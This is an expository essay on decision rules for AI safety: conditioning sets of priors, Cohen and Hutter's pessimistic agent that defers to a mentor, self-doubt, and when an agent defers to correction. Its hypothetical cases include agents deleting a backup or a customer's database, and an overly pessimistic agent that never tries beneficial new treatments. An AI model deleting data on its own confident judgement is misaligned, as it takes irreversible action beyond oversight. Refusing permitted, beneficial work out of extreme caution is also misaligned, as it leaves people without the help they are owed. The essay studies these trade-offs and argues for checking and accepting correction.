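An evaluator who updates on evidence by conditioning every prior in the set, and then applies the set-based rule, can end up with a worse decision than if she had learned nothing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007) shows this with an abstract example that fits AI evaluation well.

Suppose an evaluator knows that two thirds of a company's agents are safe. She has to predict whether a particular agent is safe, and a wrong prediction has a loss of 1. Before predicting, she will see the agent's answer to a yes-or-no question, but she doesn't know how answers relate to safety. Her set of priors therefore contains every prior that assigns probability 2/3 to the agent being safe, whatever relation it assumes between answers and safety.

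If she plans in advance, her best plan is to predict "safe" whatever the agent answers, with an expected loss of 1/3. Suppose the agent answers "yes" and she conditions each prior on this. Under some priors only safe agents say yes, and under others only unsafe ones do, so the probability that the agent is safe can now be anything from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this widening of the range dilation. Her best protection against the worst case is now to toss a coin, which has an expected loss of 1/2. The same thing happens if the agent answers "no". She therefore knows beforehand that she will abandon her plan whatever the answer is, and by her original reckoning she should accept up to 1/6 in extra expected loss to avoid hearing it. This cannot happen to someone with a single prior.

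Grünwald and Halpern explain the inconsistency by imagining an opponent who picks the probabilities. If he has to pick before anyone sees the answer, his probabilities must average two thirds across both answers, and predicting "safe" keeps the expected loss to 1/3. If he can pick after seeing the answer, he can choose the worst probabilities for that answer, and tossing a coin is the best defence. The evaluator contradicts herself only if she plans against one of these opponents and then acts as if she faced the other. Usually the relation between an agent's answers and its safety doesn't depend on when she reads the answers, so she has good reason to make a plan in advance and keep to it.

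They also prove a condition under which the two approaches agree. Conditioning gives a best advance plan if any probability the set allows for a "yes" can be combined with any probability of safety it allows after "yes" and any it allows after "no". An evaluator who knows only that agents that pass a test are safe with probability 0.95 to 0.99, and that those that fail are safe with probability 0.1 to 0.4, has such a set, so conditioning gives a best plan. The set with the two-thirds average doesn't meet the condition, because if every agent that says "yes" is unsafe, those that say "no" must be safe more than two thirds of the time to maintain the average. The journal version, *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2011), emphasises a condition of this kind, which the economists Epstein and Schneider call rectangularity.

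Suppose that, for each overall probability of safety in the set, there is a prior with that probability under which the answer is unrelated to safety. Ignoring the answer is then optimal, because no plan that uses a possibly worthless answer can guarantee a better result than the best plan that ignores it. This is uncomfortable for evaluators because it can justify ignoring a test that is probably informative. To use the test, an evaluator needs a reason to exclude the priors under which it is worthless, such as knowledge of how the test works.

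The formal case for conditioning is also weaker for sets. In *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grove and Halpern found that one list of axioms that justifies conditioning a single prior is "nowhere near sufficient" to justify conditioning a set of priors. Conditioning is easier to defend if the evaluator wants her reports to be calibrated, meaning that among the agents for which she reports a given range, the true proportion of safe agents lies within that range. Grünwald and Halpern prove that to get the narrowest calibrated ranges, she must condition on something, though it may be less specific than what she observed. In the example, she could condition only on the fact that the agent answered, and keep reporting 2/3.

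### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

An AI agent can use a similar rule to choose its own actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that starts with a single prior over world-models, which are hypotheses about how observations and rewards follow from actions, and updates it by Bayes' theorem. The agent ranks the world-models by credence and takes them from the top until their combined credence exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. It judges each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of these models, rather than by an average over all the models, and follows the policy that scores highest.

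Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete a backup, and its four world-models predict these rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| World-model | Credence | Expected reward from deleting | Expected reward from keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.12 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent would delete the backup, because the average reward from deleting is about 0.77. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic agent considers only A and B, so it also deletes the backup. With β = 0.95, it must also consider C, under which deleting is a disaster, so it keeps the backup.

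Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, weighted by its credences, and estimates the reward from letting the modeled mentor act in the sampled world. The real mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

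Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never causes such an event for the first time, unless the mentor chooses the action. The designers don't need to describe the event or think of it, as long as the agent's world-models include some that are complex enough to detect it.

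The proof uses a trap much like the one in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. For any event E, the trap is one of the agent's world-models, which matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The two make identical predictions until then, so no evidence from before E can lower the agent's credence in the trap relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the trap stays among the models the agent considers, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either chooses another action or asks the mentor. Here the trap protects against every sufficiently simple kind of unprecedented event.

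The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the guarantee holds is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

where w is the agent's prior credence in the true world-model and c is the credence in the trap divided by the credence in the truth. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. A long initial period in which the mentor chooses every action could raise w and so reduce the β needed.

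### The cost of too much caution

The theorem applies equally to harmful and beneficial novelty. A sufficiently pessimistic medical agent would probably never be the first to use a better treatment, however strong the evidence for it. The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar matters. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and choosing heads gives twice the reward of choosing tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, because neither action is new.

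Cohen and Hutter also cite an earlier experiment by Gaskett, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own agent takes too much computation to run except with very simple world-models. They prove its performance only in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes to match the mentor.

The set-based rule has the same drawback in the deployment example. If the optimistic prior were right, deploying 1,000 agents with such records would produce about 999 successes and one serious failure, for a net gain of 899. An evaluator who followed the set-based rule would refuse all 1,000 because her set included a uniform prior over failure rates. Before testing, that prior gave a 50% chance that the agent fails in more than half of all episodes, which few people who know how developers build these systems would believe. If she kept only the optimistic prior, she would deploy. The set-based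 rule therefore replaces the problem of choosing a prior with the problem of choosing which priors to include, and adding one extreme prior can reverse the decision.

Judging deployment by its worst expected result is tolerable when refusing to deploy does little harm and a mistake would be irreversible. It is much less tolerable when refusing also carries risks, for example if the agent would replace a hospital system that already loses records. The evaluator then has to calculate the worst expected result of keeping the old system too, rather than counting inaction as 0.

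### Doubting one's own judgement

Cohen and Hutter's agent asks for help when the mentor might do better. An agent may also have reason to defer because it doubts its own reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. She then notices that she is flying at 10,500 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair people's judgement before they realise it. The altitude is evidence that she may have miscalculated, though it is not evidence about the fuel. Repeating the calculation would help little if she were still impaired. A person on the ground with the same instrument readings has no such reason for doubt, so the pilot would do well to radio down and accept the answer.

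On one account, she should trust her judgement as she would a measuring instrument, only as far as its record supports. The agent in the first example about deleting files was 99% sure that it didn't need to check with anyone. By this standard, it should check if its past conclusions at that level of confidence were right only 90% of the time.

A common objection to this account is that it relies entirely on a person's track record and leaves the original evidence out. Suppose Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. On this account, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, although the evidence supports only Anton's. A revised account requires 60% confidence in whichever conclusion the evidence supports, but Ana can't tell that hers is the wrong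 one. An AI agent that has reasoned badly is in the same position, which is a good reason for its developer to give it a fixed policy of accepting outside correction. The agent can follow that policy without knowing whether it has made a mistake.

### What deference gives up

An agent with a policy of deferring also gives up some conclusions that were correct. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) examines when this is worth it. Epistemic akrasia means believing something while judging that the belief is unjustified, as an agent might if it accepted a reviewer's criticism but kept its conclusion.

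In Agolli's example, an evaluator warns an agent about 1,000 of its conclusions and is right about 900 of them. Keeping a soundly reasoned conclusion scores 1, keeping an unsound one scores −1, and giving one up scores 0. The agent may also have an internal signal, such as a measure of confidence, that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones. In the last column, which is not in Agolli's paper, keeping an unsound conclusion scores −100, as in the deployment example.

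| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score | Score if each unsound one costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 | −89,900 |
| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 | −4,405 |

Without the signal, the agent does best to defer. It loses 100 sound conclusions, but it cannot tell which ones they are. Whether deferring is best depends on the evaluator's accuracy. If only 400 of the 1,000 warnings were right, keeping every conclusion would score +200.

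With the signal, deference is no longer the best policy at equal stakes. Agolli's stronger objection concerns an agent that defers to its own assessment of its reasoning. Suppose the agent makes this assessment without the signal but with other information, and is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. Making it drop every conclusion it assesses as unsound changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the signal is present and the assessment is negative. The conclusion is sound in 57 of those cases, so the score falls from 50 to 37. An assessment that is reliable overall can still be wrong in most of the cases where it would change what the agent does.

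It is not clear that any current system has such a signal. Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which a classifier that read a model's internal activity scored 0.85 at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones, while the model's own judgement scored 0.74 and chance is 0.5. But a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. Agolli acknowledges that no study has found a signal of soundness that guides what a model keeps after a credible warning but is unavailable to the model's self-assessment.

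To avoid losing sound conclusions, Agolli proposes that criticism trigger a check instead of an automatic withdrawal. Suppose the agent reports its conclusions to others, scored as before, and each check lowers the score by 0.2 and always detects an unsound conclusion. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would score 13, while checking them first would score 36.8. The agent keeps its 57 sound conclusions, and the criticism is still useful because it identifies which conclusions to check.

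An agent can also follow different policies for its beliefs and its actions. In the last column of the table, acting on the signal would be far worse than deferring, even though the signal is as accurate as before. To justify acting at those stakes, the signal would have to be more than 900 times as likely to appear in sound cases as in unsound ones, but it is only 19 times as likely. An agent that is confident a customer's database is safe to delete can keep that belief after a warning and still leave the database alone until someone checks.
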